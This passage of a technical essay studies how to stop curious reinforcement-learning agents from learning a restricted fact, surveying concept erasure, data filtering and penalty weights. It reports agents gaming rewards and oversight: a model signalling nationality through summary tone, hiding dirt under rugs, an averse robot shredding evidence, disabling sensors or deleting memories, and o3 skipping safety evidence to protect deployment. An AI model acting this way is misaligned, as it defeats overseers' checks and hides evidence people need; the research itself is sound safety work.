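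Experiments can't identify the effect if the action influences some variable W that influences the outcome along both a kept path and a cut path. Statisticians call such a W a "recanting witness". In models without hidden common causes, this is the only obstacle to identifying the effect. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory whose claims researchers could check in randomised trials, and it closely matches the counterfactual theory except when there is a recanting witness.

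For a curious agent, W is its own record of observations. These observations affect its later reward through its belief about P and through its belief about R. Designers want to keep the first effect and cut the second. The agent's beliefs are software, so designers can rerun an update with a blank screen in place of the real one. They can't rerun events in the hospital ward, so they need a simulator to find out what the robot would have seen if it had waited, and the accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of that simulator.

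Effects over a single step don't have this problem, so designers could make the agent care about only one step at a time. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) does this by giving each action its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, which reflects how useful the action looks for the future. The paper proves that the agent then has a control incentive over the current state, reward and approval, but over nothing later. With a curiosity reward of this kind, the single-step scores in the table would be enough, because no later bonus could make R worth reading. But the agent would no longer plan ahead itself, so it would walk down an empty corridor towards a new room only if the overseer approved of the first step.

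The approval can reopen the path if it depends on outcomes. In one of the MONA experiments, a language model summarised loan applications and then made decisions from the summaries, without being supposed to use the applicant's nationality. One version of the experiment based the approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model would make from each summary. The model learned to signal nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy responded to it. The paper also cautions that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur, since a model may have learned it elsewhere.

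### Permitted knowledge behind R

Cutting the path through R also removes the reward for permitted knowledge that the agent can reach only through R. In the drug trial, suppose the drug either helps or harms, and let P be 1 if it helps. The robot sees that the patients on vial A are doing better. Either the drug helps and vial A holds it, or the drug harms and vial A holds the placebo. This observation is the XOR from the two-bit example, and the robot needs R to work out P from it.

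With Wait as the baseline, the robot earns nothing for opening the cupboard, as the designers intended. But because no display in the building shows P directly, the robot also earns nothing for learning about P, the question the trial is meant to answer, even when it compares the two groups of patients. With Read R as the baseline, the robot earns a full bit for the comparison and still nothing for opening the cupboard. Read R is therefore a much better baseline for a blind trial, although it looks stranger.

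Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found a similar loss when they cut the path from one player's signal to the other player's decision in two small games. In the first game, a player who is strong nine times in ten can defend or retreat, and wants above all to avoid an attack. If the path isn't cut, the player learns to defend even when weak, which makes it look strong. Cutting the path makes it learn to retreat when weak, because a weak player prefers retreating if the effect on the other player's decision is ignored.

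In the second game, a player knows a number from 0 to 2 and can earn points only by influencing another player's bet on it. Cutting the path stopped the deception but left the player with no reason to do anything, so it learned nothing. An alternative called shielding checks each policy for deception during training and rejects the deceptive ones. Shielding reached the best honest result in both games. The check covered every possible situation, which was feasible only because the games were tiny.

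### Side effects and stability

If the diagram is right and the baseline doesn't depend on the action, the method guarantees that an agent that maximises the path-specific objective has no instrumental control incentive over its belief about R. The agent may still change that belief while pursuing something else.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate the difference with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the process. He would no longer want to start the fire if he were guaranteed the money anyway, but he would still want to if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to get the money but not to destroy the car. Ward and colleagues prove that intention in this sense requires the same path of arrows as a control incentive. An agent with the corrected reward would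 likewise learn R as an unintended side effect, and the lack of intent would not reduce any resulting harm.

Whether such side effects matter depends on what Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. A variable is stable if actions that aren't aimed at it are unlikely to change it for the worse. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, because people already live among many competing influences. Their recommender simulation is unstable, which is why preferences kept drifting. They also say stability seems hard to prove, although a single harmful example can disprove it.

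The belief about which vial holds the drug is highly unstable, because one look at the list settles it and no later change to the reward will make the robot uncertain again. Ties between actions make that look likely. If an agent has learned everything permitted and flips a coin at each step between Read R and Wait, the probability that it reads R within ten steps is 1,023 in 1,024.

Side effects can also be systematic. An agent with no interest in the list will still keep going to the room where it is kept if the most interesting permitted facts are there too. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe the same risk for a recommender if the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them.

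A larger body of restricted knowledge may be more stable. An agent that happens to see one page of a long laboratory protocol learns little, because it would need many pages to learn the whole procedure. Designers can roughly estimate this stability by letting an agent explore at random, without any curiosity reward, and measuring how much it learns about R. In the recommender simulation, the same comparison showed how much preferences drifted without any attempt to change them.

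## Removing restricted features from the world model

A robot with a corrected reward still learns and remembers R whenever it looks at the list. Designers who don't want the robot to know R at all can change its world model so that the model can't record which vial holds the drug. With a prediction-error bonus, this change gives the robot a permanent reason to look at R, even though designers might expect an agent to have no curiosity about a fact it can't represent.

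A world model usually begins with an encoder, a network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers called features. The rest of the model uses only these features, so designers try to remove all information about R from them while keeping everything else.

### Training against an adversary

The oldest approach trains two networks against each other. *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015) used it to remove sensitive information from features, and also to remove text from images, which is close to what a robot with a camera would need. Applied to a world model, each round of training has four steps:

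1. The encoder turns an observation into features.
2. A predictor uses the features to predict the next observation.
3. Another network, the adversary, uses the same features to guess R, and learns from its mistakes.
4. The encoder changes so that the predictor does better and the adversary does worse.

In symbols, the encoder minimises

L(predictor) − λ L(adversary)

where L is a network's loss, or error, and λ sets how much the removal of R counts. Programmers usually put a gradient-reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. It passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the correction that comes back by −λ, so whatever would have helped the adversary pushes the encoder the other way.

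R can remain in an encoding even when the adversary does no better than chance, as Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained encoders on tweets for a harmless task, such as predicting whether the tweet had come with a positive or a negative emoji, while an adversary tried to guess something about the author. In one run the adversary guessed race with 49.0 per cent accuracy, where chance was 50. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. This classifier reached 56.0 per cent, and 59.7 per cent on tweets that had played no part in the adversarial training.

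| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversary in training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji sentiment | Race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Whether the tweet mentions a user | Age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Stronger adversaries helped only a little. With five adversaries, the new classifier's accuracy on race in the sentiment task fell to 54.8 per cent. With ten, or with λ at 5, the encoder no longer learned the task. When the researchers correlated race with sentiment in the training data, every larger adversary they tried increased the leak, from 60.6 per cent to as much as 69.4.

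Weak guesses like these can be combined, as the clues from the 101 patients were. If the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 tweets by the same author would be right about 89 per cent of the time. An attacker could likewise combine many weak guesses from a robot that sees R's display all day.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested several newer methods, including an adversarial one that retrains the whole language model, and found that a suitable classifier could still partly recover the attributes they were meant to erase.

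### Erasing the direction that separates the classes

A guarantee is possible if the attacker can use only a linear predictor, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. *LEACE* (2023) calls R linearly guarded if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss function, such as squared error. The paper proves that this is true exactly when the features have the same average for every value of R.

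Half of the proof follows directly from Jensen's inequality. A linear predictor's expected loss is at least what it would be if each example's features were replaced by the average for its value of R. If those averages are all the same, the predictor gives the same output for every example on the averaged features, so it can't beat a constant.

The eraser that follows from this needs no training:

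r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average of the features x. W rescales the features so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally, P picks out the directions that separate the values of R, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. The eraser changes the features less, in mean squared distance, than any other eraser of this linear kind. If R is a single bit, the eraser removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out. On short biographies, it left linear classifiers unable to predict gender better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent.

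The two-bit example shows how much can survive erasure. Each bit is 1 or −1, R equals P nine times in ten, and the features are P and R themselves. The eraser sets the feature for R to zero and changes the feature for P to P − 0.8R.

| P | R | Probability | P − 0.8R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.2 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.45 | −0.2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.05 | 1.8 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.05 | −1.8 |

The average is zero whether R is 1 or −1, so the guarantee holds. But the four values are all different, so a lookup table recovers R every time. Even the rule "R is 1 if the number is positive" is right nine times in ten, because the guarantee covers convex losses, not the share of correct guesses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that the guarantee also doesn't cover a measure of how well a score ranks cases. It adds that the averages need to be equal only over all cases together, so they can differ within a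 subgroup. Among the cases where P is 1, the number is either 0.2 or 1.8, so a linear predictor separates the two values of R perfectly.

The averages also depend on where the agent goes, and a curious agent keeps changing its route. If the robot moves to a ward where P and R are unrelated, P − 0.8R averages −0.8 when R is 1 and 0.8 when R is −1. Then even the linear guarantee no longer holds, and the designers must refit the eraser.

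Erasure also worsens a model's predictions when the model relies on the erased concept. *LEACE* erases information about each word's part of speech from every layer of several language models. Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion parameters, normally needs 0.64 bits to predict each byte of text. Removing random directions raised this to 0.66, while removing parts of speech raised it to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 of a baseline that ignores context.

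### Guarding against every predictor

World models are nonlinear networks, so they can use whatever information a linear eraser leaves behind. Several methods use a similarity function called a kernel to map the features into a much larger space, then erase linearly there. Akbari and colleagues explain that this protects R only against predictors that are linear in that particular space, so a nonlinear predictor can still predict R.

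Obliviator aims to make features independent of the unwanted attribute R, so that no predictor could use them to infer R. It measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares how similar each pair of examples is in features and in R. HSIC is high when the two similarities rise and fall together. With suitable kernels, it is zero only if the features and R are independent. Obliviator trains a series of encoders to lower the HSIC between the features and R while keeping it high between the features and the information worth saving.

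The guarantee holds only when HSIC is exactly zero under the true distribution. A program has to estimate HSIC from a sample and balance reducing it against keeping other information. Even a small HSIC can accompany a large leak. For example, suppose P and R are independent bits written as 1 and −1, and the kernel for the features is Gaussian with width 3. The HSIC with R is 0.090 if the features are P and R, but 0.010 if they are P and the XOR of P and R, although R is just as easy to recover exactly. An encoder could therefore lower HSIC by storing R in a less direct form. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) proves more generally that lowering HSIC does not always lower mutual information.

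*MANCE* (2026) points out that Obliviator's output may have a different number of features from its input, so the cleaned features don't always fit back into the original model.

*LEACE* conjectures that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering R, without damaging the features, requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, the features contain R in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to locate R before removing it. The designers of a simulated drug trial know how the data arose, so they could cut the link between R and the robot's observations.

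### What perfect removal can keep

Suppose an eraser does achieve independence. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) proves a ceiling on how much information it can keep. If X stands for the original features and Z for the cleaned ones, then I(Z;R) = 0 implies

I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|R).

Because Z comes from X alone, I(Z;X) equals I(Z;R) + I(Z;X|R). Perfect removal makes I(Z;R) zero, so Z can then keep at most H(X|R) bits about X. When X consists of P and R, this limit is H(P|R), which is also the total that the subtracted reward gives over a whole run. If R equals P nine times in ten, the limit is 0.469 bits. A model that keeps more must leak at least the excess, so one that keeps a full bit leaks at least 0.531 bits about R, which is exactly the amount that storing P leaks.

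The paper also constructs functions that reach the ceiling when the features have matching distributions for every value of R. In the example, one such function keeps only the XOR, which is independent of R and carries 0.469 bits about the pair. But the XOR alone gives no information about P, which the designers wanted to keep. They could instead use a random rule that records P whenever the two bits differ and one time in nine when they agree, and otherwise records a blank. That record is also independent of R and gives 0.2 bits about P, so this rule removes R perfectly but loses four fifths of the permitted bit.

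In the paper's tests on artificial data, linear erasers kept a lot of information but leaked the concept, while earlier nonlinear erasers removed the concept but lost much of the other information. The constructed functions did better on both counts, but they need the exact probability of every feature vector, which the researchers had to estimate for real text.

| Method | Predictors that cannot recover R | What the guarantee needs |
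|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None guaranteed | |
| Linear erasure | Linear ones, judged by a convex loss | Correct averages for the agent's current behaviour |
| Linear erasure in a kernel's space | Linear ones in that space | The same, in that space |
| HSIC of exactly zero | All | Suitable kernels and the true distribution |
| Perfect erasure functions | All | A finite set of feature vectors, each tied to one value of R, with known probabilities |

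### World models that redraw the screen

Most of these methods come from work on text and images, where a program can edit each example separately. But a world model carries information forward in time. The widely used Dreamer family keeps a running memory, called a hidden state, and trains its policy on its own predictions. *MuDreamer* (2024) explains that Dreamer also learns to reconstruct each image from its hidden state, so all information about the observation must pass through that state.

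The reconstruction loss rewards the encoder for keeping R. Suppose 500 black or white pixels depend on R. Without R, the model can only predict grey for them, at a squared error of 0.25 each, or 125 in total. An adversary that can't recover R at all has a loss of 0.69 nats. Under the objective above, removing R therefore lowers the encoder's total loss only if λ exceeds about 180, but Elazar and Goldberg could not train their sentiment encoder with λ at 5. Designers could blank out those pixels in the reconstruction target, or use a model that doesn't reconstruct images, such as *MuDreamer*.

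Restricted features need to be removed from the memory as well as the encoder. An eraser that handles one screen at a time has the same flaw as the memoryless reward. It leaves both P and the XOR intact, and R can be computed from a hidden state that contains both. Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of a leaky and a guarded encoder and traced most of the leak to the recurrent network, which accumulates information from word to word.

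In *ADE*, He and Zhang (2026) edit the memory of a trained Dreamer model to remove planted triggers, which make the model mispredict when a certain pattern appears, and outdated physics, such as the wrong friction. During the original training, a program keeps running totals of the features and their products. To remove some of the data, it subtracts that data's share of the totals and finds the feature directions that the remaining data hardly use. It then removes the trigger from those directions. Anything in the model's input can persist in its hidden state, so the program treats every later step of an affected episode as contaminated and replays those steps after each round of edits. In two simulated robots, this eliminated the triggers 4.4 times faster than further training did.

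Removing a trigger in this way leaves predictions unchanged along the directions found in ordinary data, so it can fully cancel a trigger only if the trigger lies outside those directions. R's display would probably overlap with them, because a list of vials looks like any other list in the hospital. He and Zhang handle such overlap by recalibrating the model's outputs towards predictions based on the remaining data. They remove triggers and stale physics rather than a declared fact, so their results don't show how much of R would remain.

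### One bit, a hundred surprises

None of the works on removal above discusses curiosity, and the calculations below follow from the definitions of the bonuses. Suppose R is fixed during a run and its display shows it at every visit. The bonus is the surprise of each observation, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the world model gave that observation. An intact model gives R's display a probability of 1/2 at the first visit, so the agent receives a bonus of one bit. The model then stores R and predicts the display perfectly, so the bonus is zero for the next 99 visits.

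A model that can't represent R assigns probability 1/2 to what the display shows every time, so the agent receives one bit of reward at every visit, or 100 bits for 100 visits. The display acts as a noisy television, even though the fact it shows is fixed. At a discount factor of 0.9, looking at the display forever is worth 10 bits, so an agent with nothing else to learn would accept a penalty of up to 10 bits to reach it.

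Partial removal creates a weaker form of the same attraction, which grows as the designers remove R more thoroughly. If Z is what the model's memory retains, the expected surprise per visit is H(R|Z). If the model can guess R correctly from Z nine times in ten, the expected surprise is still 0.469 bits per visit, or about 47 bits over 100 visits.

This can happen only if R varies between runs. If vial A held the drug in every run, the part of the model that predicts the screen could store that fact in its own weights, even if R had been removed from the features. The adversary would also have no examples of the other value to learn from.

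The effect is different for other bonuses. An information-gain bonus is zero for R's display, because the cleaned model has no distribution over R to update. A visit-count bonus on raw screens totals about 18.6 over 100 visits with either model, because it doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

### Computing the bonus on cleaned features

The remedy is to measure surprise at the cleaned features instead of the screen. If the encoder gives the same output for both values of R, the model can predict that output and no surprise remains. The next table compares the total bonus from 100 visits to each display. The cleaned model's features and memory can hold P, but neither R nor the XOR. The agent reads P before it visits the XOR display.

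| Display | Intact model, surprise at the screen | Cleaned model, surprise at the screen | Cleaned model, surprise at the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| XOR, after P | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Coin | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the curiosity bonus is computed on the screen, a world model without the restricted features makes R's display as rewarding as Coin. Computing the bonus on the model's features instead fixes this problem, but Coin remains as rewarding as before.

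Experiments with ordinary noise suggest a way to deal with Coin too. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, trained agents to navigate mazes, some of which contained distracting random observations. One bonus rewarded errors in predicting observations. The other, hidden state curiosity, rewarded the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probability distributions over its hidden variables before and after each observation. The noise hindered agents with the prediction-error bonus, while those with hidden state curiosity were resilient to it. For a restricted fact, hidden state curiosity would work only if the hidden variables were free of R, since otherwise the agent would be rewarded for learning R.

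The memory must also follow a fixed rule about what to keep. An eraser that allows either P or the XOR, but not both, might keep whichever arrived last. The agent could then alternate between reading the two, forgetting one each time it learned the other, and earn one bit of curiosity reward at every step.

An eraser that sometimes fails can give the agent more curiosity reward than no eraser would. Suppose it fails to remove R at random on one visit in 20, and the cleaned memory can't retain R. The model gives each of R's two values a 1/40 chance of appearing, so each failure is a surprise of 5.3 bits. Each of the other visits gives about 0.07 bits, because a failure was possible. Over 100 visits, the agent earns about 34 bits on average, compared with 1 bit if its model were unmodified. Even an eraser that fails once in 1,000 visits gives the agent about 1.2 bits per 100 visits, slightly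 more than it would earn with no eraser.

The cleaned features can also be too poor to support curiosity about anything else. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* reports that two nonlinear erasure methods mapped all of their features into a small region. If an agent's bonus is the distance between predicted and actual features, this would shrink the bonus for permitted discoveries as well as restricted ones.

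In the drug trial, removing R causes the most trouble when the model predicts patients' results. Suppose 80% of patients recover on the drug and 40% on the placebo. The average uncertainty about whether the next patient on vial A will recover is 0.846 bits for a model given R and 0.971 bits for a model that can't represent it. If recovery is a permitted feature, the difference adds about an eighth of a bit to the robot's bonus for every patient it watches. After 1,000 patients that comes to about 125 bits, because the model can't learn R, which is only one bit. The designers could prevent this by removing recovery from the features too, but then the robot would have no record of who got better.

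### Never supplying the data

Designers can also keep R out of the training data instead of removing it from the model later. O'Brien and colleagues, whose filter for weapons-related biology was described earlier, compared the two approaches in language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their strictest filter dropped 8.42 per cent of the documents from the main stage of training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training, even with the trained text classifier, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

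To remove knowledge after training, the researchers used circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that restricted text no longer produces the same internal activations. The two methods did about equally well on direct questions but differed when the researchers tried to bring the knowledge back.

| Test | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text | Knowledge stays absent | Knowledge soon returns |
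| Further training on restricted biology | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gives way far sooner |
| Answer supplied in the prompt | Model uses it | Model often fails to use it |
| Further training, with the answer in the prompt | Fails | Fails |

Combining the two protected better against several attacks than either did alone, but not against the attack in the bottom row. The researchers also trained models on false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn, but found no convincing benefit.

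*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) gives one reason why removal after training is fragile. It tests image classifiers that have been made to forget one class of pictures, using several methods. The methods seem to have worked if you look only at the classifiers' outputs, but a single linear layer trained on the frozen features can still pick out the forgotten class.

A curious robot keeps training its world model as it explores, and this kind of further training undoes removal in language models. The eraser therefore has to stay in place for as long as the robot learns.

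Withholding data from a robot needs care too. If the programmer drops every observation of R from the training data, the prediction error at R's display stays high, as it does in a masked state without training, and the agent again earns a bonus at every visit. A program would have to replace the display with a constant image before either the model or the bonus received it. The model would soon learn to predict that image, and the bonus would stop. This again requires a recogniser that rarely fails, because a robot with an ordinary memory needs only one unfiltered look at the list to learn it. The filtered language models took so long to relearn the removed material because it was a whole field of biology.

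## Choosing between indifference and aversion

Every correction described so far can be slightly off. A designer may therefore want to overcorrect, so that learning R lowers the agent's reward and a small error doesn't give the agent a reason to seek R out. But an averse agent will give up other rewards to avoid learning R.

### One weight, three regimes

For an information-gain bonus, a single number sets the strength of the correction. It is the weight λ on the deduction for restricted bits:

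r = I(P,R;O|h) − λ I(R;O|h)

By the chain rule behind the subtracted reward, this equals

r = I(P;O|R,h) + (1 − λ) I(R;O|h)

so each bit about R is worth 1 − λ to the agent. With λ below 1 the agent seeks R, at 1 it is indifferent, and above 1 it is averse. The calculations with λ below extend the subtracted reward and don't come from a published experiment.

Suppose a sensor will show R, a fair bit, at the next step unless the agent disables it at a cost of 0.3.

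| λ | Reward if the sensor stays on | Reward if the agent disables it | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −0.3 | Leaves it on, and would pay up to 1 to protect it |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | Leaves it on, and would pay up to 0.5 to protect it |
| 1 | 0 | −0.3 | Leaves it on |
| 1.25 | −0.25 | −0.3 | Leaves it on |
| 2 | −1 | −0.3 | Disables it |

The agent disables the sensor when λ is above 1.3. That threshold falls as the sensor reveals more, because disabling it reduces the agent's reward by a fixed amount, while the loss from leaving it on grows with every bit. If the sensor is about to show a ten-bit code, the agent disables it at any λ above 1.03.

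A weight of 1 on the deduction is neutral only if the bonus and the deduction are on the same scale. If a normaliser doubles the bonus but not the deduction, the neutral weight is 2. If an agent has no curiosity bonus, the deduction has nothing to cancel, so any deduction makes the agent averse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggests penalising an agent's mutual information with part of its environment, for instance to stop it from working out how its reward is generated. Even a small penalty of this kind makes an agent with only a task reward averse.

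### A margin for estimation error

If a predictor underestimates the information about R by 20 per cent, a penalty weight of λ = 1 deducts only 0.8 bits for each bit the agent learns about R. The agent still gains 0.2 bits, so it has an incentive to learn about R. Raising λ to 1/0.8 = 1.25 removes this incentive. But wherever the estimate is exact, the higher weight deducts 1.25 bits for each bit learned, and the net loss of 0.25 bits makes the agent averse to R.

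If the estimate were 20 per cent too low everywhere, λ = 1.25 would make the agent exactly indifferent. If estimates range from 80 to 110 per cent of the true value, λ must still be 1.25 to remove every incentive to seek restricted knowledge, but this creates an aversion of 0.375 times the true value where the estimate is highest. Setting λ by the average error doesn't work either, because an incentive remains where the estimates are lowest, and training leads the agent there.

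Real estimators vary in this way. *NMINE* (2026) compares two estimators of a normalised form of mutual information on data with up to eight dimensions. As the number of dimensions increases, KSG, which uses the distances between neighbouring data points, overestimates more and more, while the neural estimator underestimates. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) tests neural estimators on data whose true information is between 2 and 10 bits. One estimator roughly matched the best one on simple Gaussian data but did worse on images and text. A designer who calibrated λ on thermometer readings could therefore leave the robot with a pull towards whatever it sees through its camera.

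*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) acknowledges that no estimator is unbiased everywhere and offers a way to detect the bias. The method runs the estimator on subsets of the data of different sizes and extrapolates from how the estimate changes. This also gives error bars, which a designer needs to choose a margin. With images of 784 dimensions, the method gave nearly exact values from about 10,000 samples. A curious agent keeps changing its own data, though, so the designers would have to repeat the check as it explores.

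Some errors are too large for any sensible margin to cover. The logistic regression that missed the XOR gave an estimate of zero, which no finite λ can correct. Large bodies of knowledge can also be badly underestimated. McAllester and Stratos proved a limit under which a million samples can certify at most about 47 bits. If a restricted manual held 470 bits and the program deducted only what it could certify, λ would have to be at least 10. The agent would then lose nine bits for each bit about R that the estimator measured exactly.

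It may be better to make the errors cancel. If one world model supplies both the bonus and the deduction, and underestimates both by 20 per cent at R's display, a weight of 1 still cancels the bonus, so the agent isn't drawn to the display. Designers lose this advantage when they train a separate predictor for R.

### What an averse agent may do

With λ = 2, learning R lowers the reward of the robot in the drug trial by one bit. If the doctors plan to read out the list when the trial ends, the robot gains by shredding it first, provided that shredding it lowers the reward by less than the loss it prevents. The robot could also unplug its own camera.

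Aversion also discourages permitted work. When R equals P nine times in ten, reading P reveals 0.531 bits about R and gives a reward of 1 − 0.531λ. The reward is 0.469 at λ = 1 but −0.062 at λ = 2, where the averse agent would rather wait than learn the permitted bit.

An averse agent may also delete memories. Suppose the reward counts forgetting as negative learning. At λ = 2, learning R lowers the agent's reward by one bit, and deleting R restores it. The agent may also have reason to delete permitted memories. If it knows P and is about to see the XOR, seeing it will lower its reward by one bit. Deleting P first also lowers the reward by one bit, but the XOR then adds one, because it no longer reveals R. The agent therefore ends up with one more bit of reward if it forgets P, which it was supposed to learn. A bonus that counted only gains would not reward deleting R, but any curious agent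 could then increase its reward by forgetting permitted facts and learning them again.

Researchers have trained agents to avoid surprise in general, which is like reversing the sign of the whole curiosity reward. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Creus Castanyer et al., 2024) describes an agent that received more reward for states that were more probable given those it had already visited. The agent stood still in a static maze, but when placed among randomly moving butterflies, it chased and caught them because a caught butterfly could no longer create new configurations.

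An averse agent may even accept some of what it avoids to prevent more. In a haunted-house game in *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019), the doors move between episodes, so looking for them is surprising, but they lead to a quiet room that the pursuing enemies can't enter. An agent averse to a long restricted file might likewise read its first page to find and destroy the rest. These experiments demonstrate the incentive, but they don't measure how strong it would be for one declared fact among many permitted ones.

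Penalizing particular tactics can help if the designers know them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and so closes its eyes. Osei (2026) built a similar example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, using a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The agent earned reward for cells that a sensor didn't read as dirty, and it learned to hide dirt under rugs. In its final run, it covered two cells and took nothing to the bin.

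Osei then trained an agent with a penalty for covering dirt and for still carrying it at the end. This agent used no rugs and delivered two pieces, but it finished still carrying a third, so the penalty had not removed every evasion. The agent also trained for longer and on demonstrations of honest cleaning, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. A hospital robot has many more ways to avoid learning R than the two ways to fool the sensor in Osei's game.

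### People who would rather not know

Research on people gives some idea of the range of avoidance tactics, although it is not evidence about AI. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) review this research and count avoidance as active only if people know the information is available and would decline it even if it were free. In one experiment they cite, 5 per cent of participants gave up $10 to avoid a test result for one type of herpes, and 16 per cent did so for a type that most of them considered more serious.

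Their review describes five tactics. People stay away from the source of the information, pay no attention to the information, interpret it in a biased way, forget it, or handicap themselves so that the outcome reveals little. In an experiment on the last tactic, participants who doubted that they could repeat a good test result were more likely to choose a drug that would impair their performance on the next test. A robot averse to R could similarly contaminate its own assays so that the results no longer distinguish the vials, and designers who watched only the camera and the cupboard would miss this.

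The review also describes a theory that fits λ closely. If someone's utility is a concave (downward-curving) function of their beliefs, information lowers their expected utility, because the possible disappointment outweighs the possible relief. The agent's beliefs about R are worth (λ − 1)H(R) to it. Since entropy is concave, this function is concave when λ is above 1, flat when λ is 1, and curves upwards when λ is below 1. Golman and colleagues point out that concavity predicts far more avoidance than people show, since people will even pay for information they can't use. For the agent, though, the prediction follows directly from the reward its designers wrote.

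People mostly avoid bad news, whereas an averse agent loses the same amount whichever answer it learns when R is a fair bit. Human ignorance can also be useful, and Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel's 2016 review of deliberate ignorance includes impartiality among its uses.

### Failing to look is weak evidence of aversion

The requirement that people would decline the information even if it were free is also useful for machines. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) had four language models decide whether to inspect safety evidence before deploying a system. In 50 selected scenarios, all four always looked when the evidence was free and created no obligations. When looking meant losing 60 points, against 100 for a successful deployment, they looked between 18 and 72 per cent of the time. Someone who saw only the second result might diagnose aversion,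 but the first rules it out.

One model, OpenAI's o3, did decline free evidence. It looked only 40 per cent of the time when finding a problem would oblige it to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the deployment. Removing the threat of cancellation raised the rate to 86 per cent. So an agent can avoid information even when it isn't penalised for knowing it, because knowing threatens some other reward. The models' explanations of their behaviour were unreliable. They often cited the probability of a problem, which had little effect on most of their decisions.

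Agents can also overlook information without avoiding it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) studies language-model agents that come across the solution to their task and don't use it. On a software repair benchmark, two models did not mention the solution in over 96 per cent of such cases, and no model in the study rejected a solution because it suspected a trap.

### The margin is also a motive

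At λ = 1, any small motive can decide what the agent does about R. If disabling the sensor carried no penalty, the agent would be indifferent, and saving a little battery power would be reason enough to switch it off. A reward of 0.01 for passing the open list would make the robot look. Aversion protects against such accidents, since at λ = 1.25 a stray motive to learn one bit about R must exceed 0.25 to have any effect.

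But the agent will also pay up to 0.25 to prevent itself from learning that bit. The margin and the new motive are both λ − 1 per bit, so designers can't increase one without the other. They can only look for a weight that is large enough to outweigh stray motives and too small to pay for sabotage. Let m be the largest stray motive to learn a one-bit R, c the cost of the cheapest way to prevent it, and k the ratio of estimated to true information. A suitable weight satisfies

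(1 + m)/k_min ≤ λ ≤ (1 + c)/k_max

With exact estimates, m = 0.1 and c = 0.3, any λ from 1.1 to 1.3 works. If some estimates are 20 per cent too low, the lower limit rises to 1.375, so no λ works. The range also closes for large restricted regions. For a file of 1,000 bits that the agent can delete at a cost of 0.3, λ can't exceed 1.0003, which leaves almost no room for error.

Indifference therefore seems the better default wherever people will later need the evidence, as in an audit or at the end of a blind trial, because an averse agent has a reason to attack it. A small margin of aversion is reasonable if the designers have measured their errors and prevention is hard for the agent. They can make it harder by bolting down the sensor and keeping copies of the list out of reach. If restricted knowledge helps with the task, the agent can have a motive to acquire it that is much larger than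 any such margin.

### Charging only for deliberate acquisition

Designers could try to combine the two by making the agent indifferent to R when it arrives unprompted and averse to fetching it. One way is to keep λ at 1 and add a charge:

r = I(P,R;O|h) − I(R;O|h) − κ max(0, G − G₀)

Here G is the information about R that the agent gains, G₀ is what it would have gained under a harmless baseline such as Wait, and κ is the size of the penalty. If the sensor is going to show R anyway, G and G₀ are both 1, so the agent receives no penalty and leaves the sensor on. If the agent reads R when waiting would have revealed nothing, it receives a penalty of κ. Without the limit at zero, disabling a sensor that was going to show R would make G − G₀ equal to −1, and the agent would receive a reward of κ.

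Like V₀ in the corrective reward, G₀ is hard to estimate. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* warns that doing nothing isn't always a passive baseline, since someone carrying a heavy box can't safely just stop. It suggests using a known safe policy instead, as the policy counterfactual does. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that when the agent's estimate of the world is wrong, designers must still use that estimate to calculate such corrections. The agent plans with it, so a charge that balances only in a more accurate model could still give the agent a reason to act.

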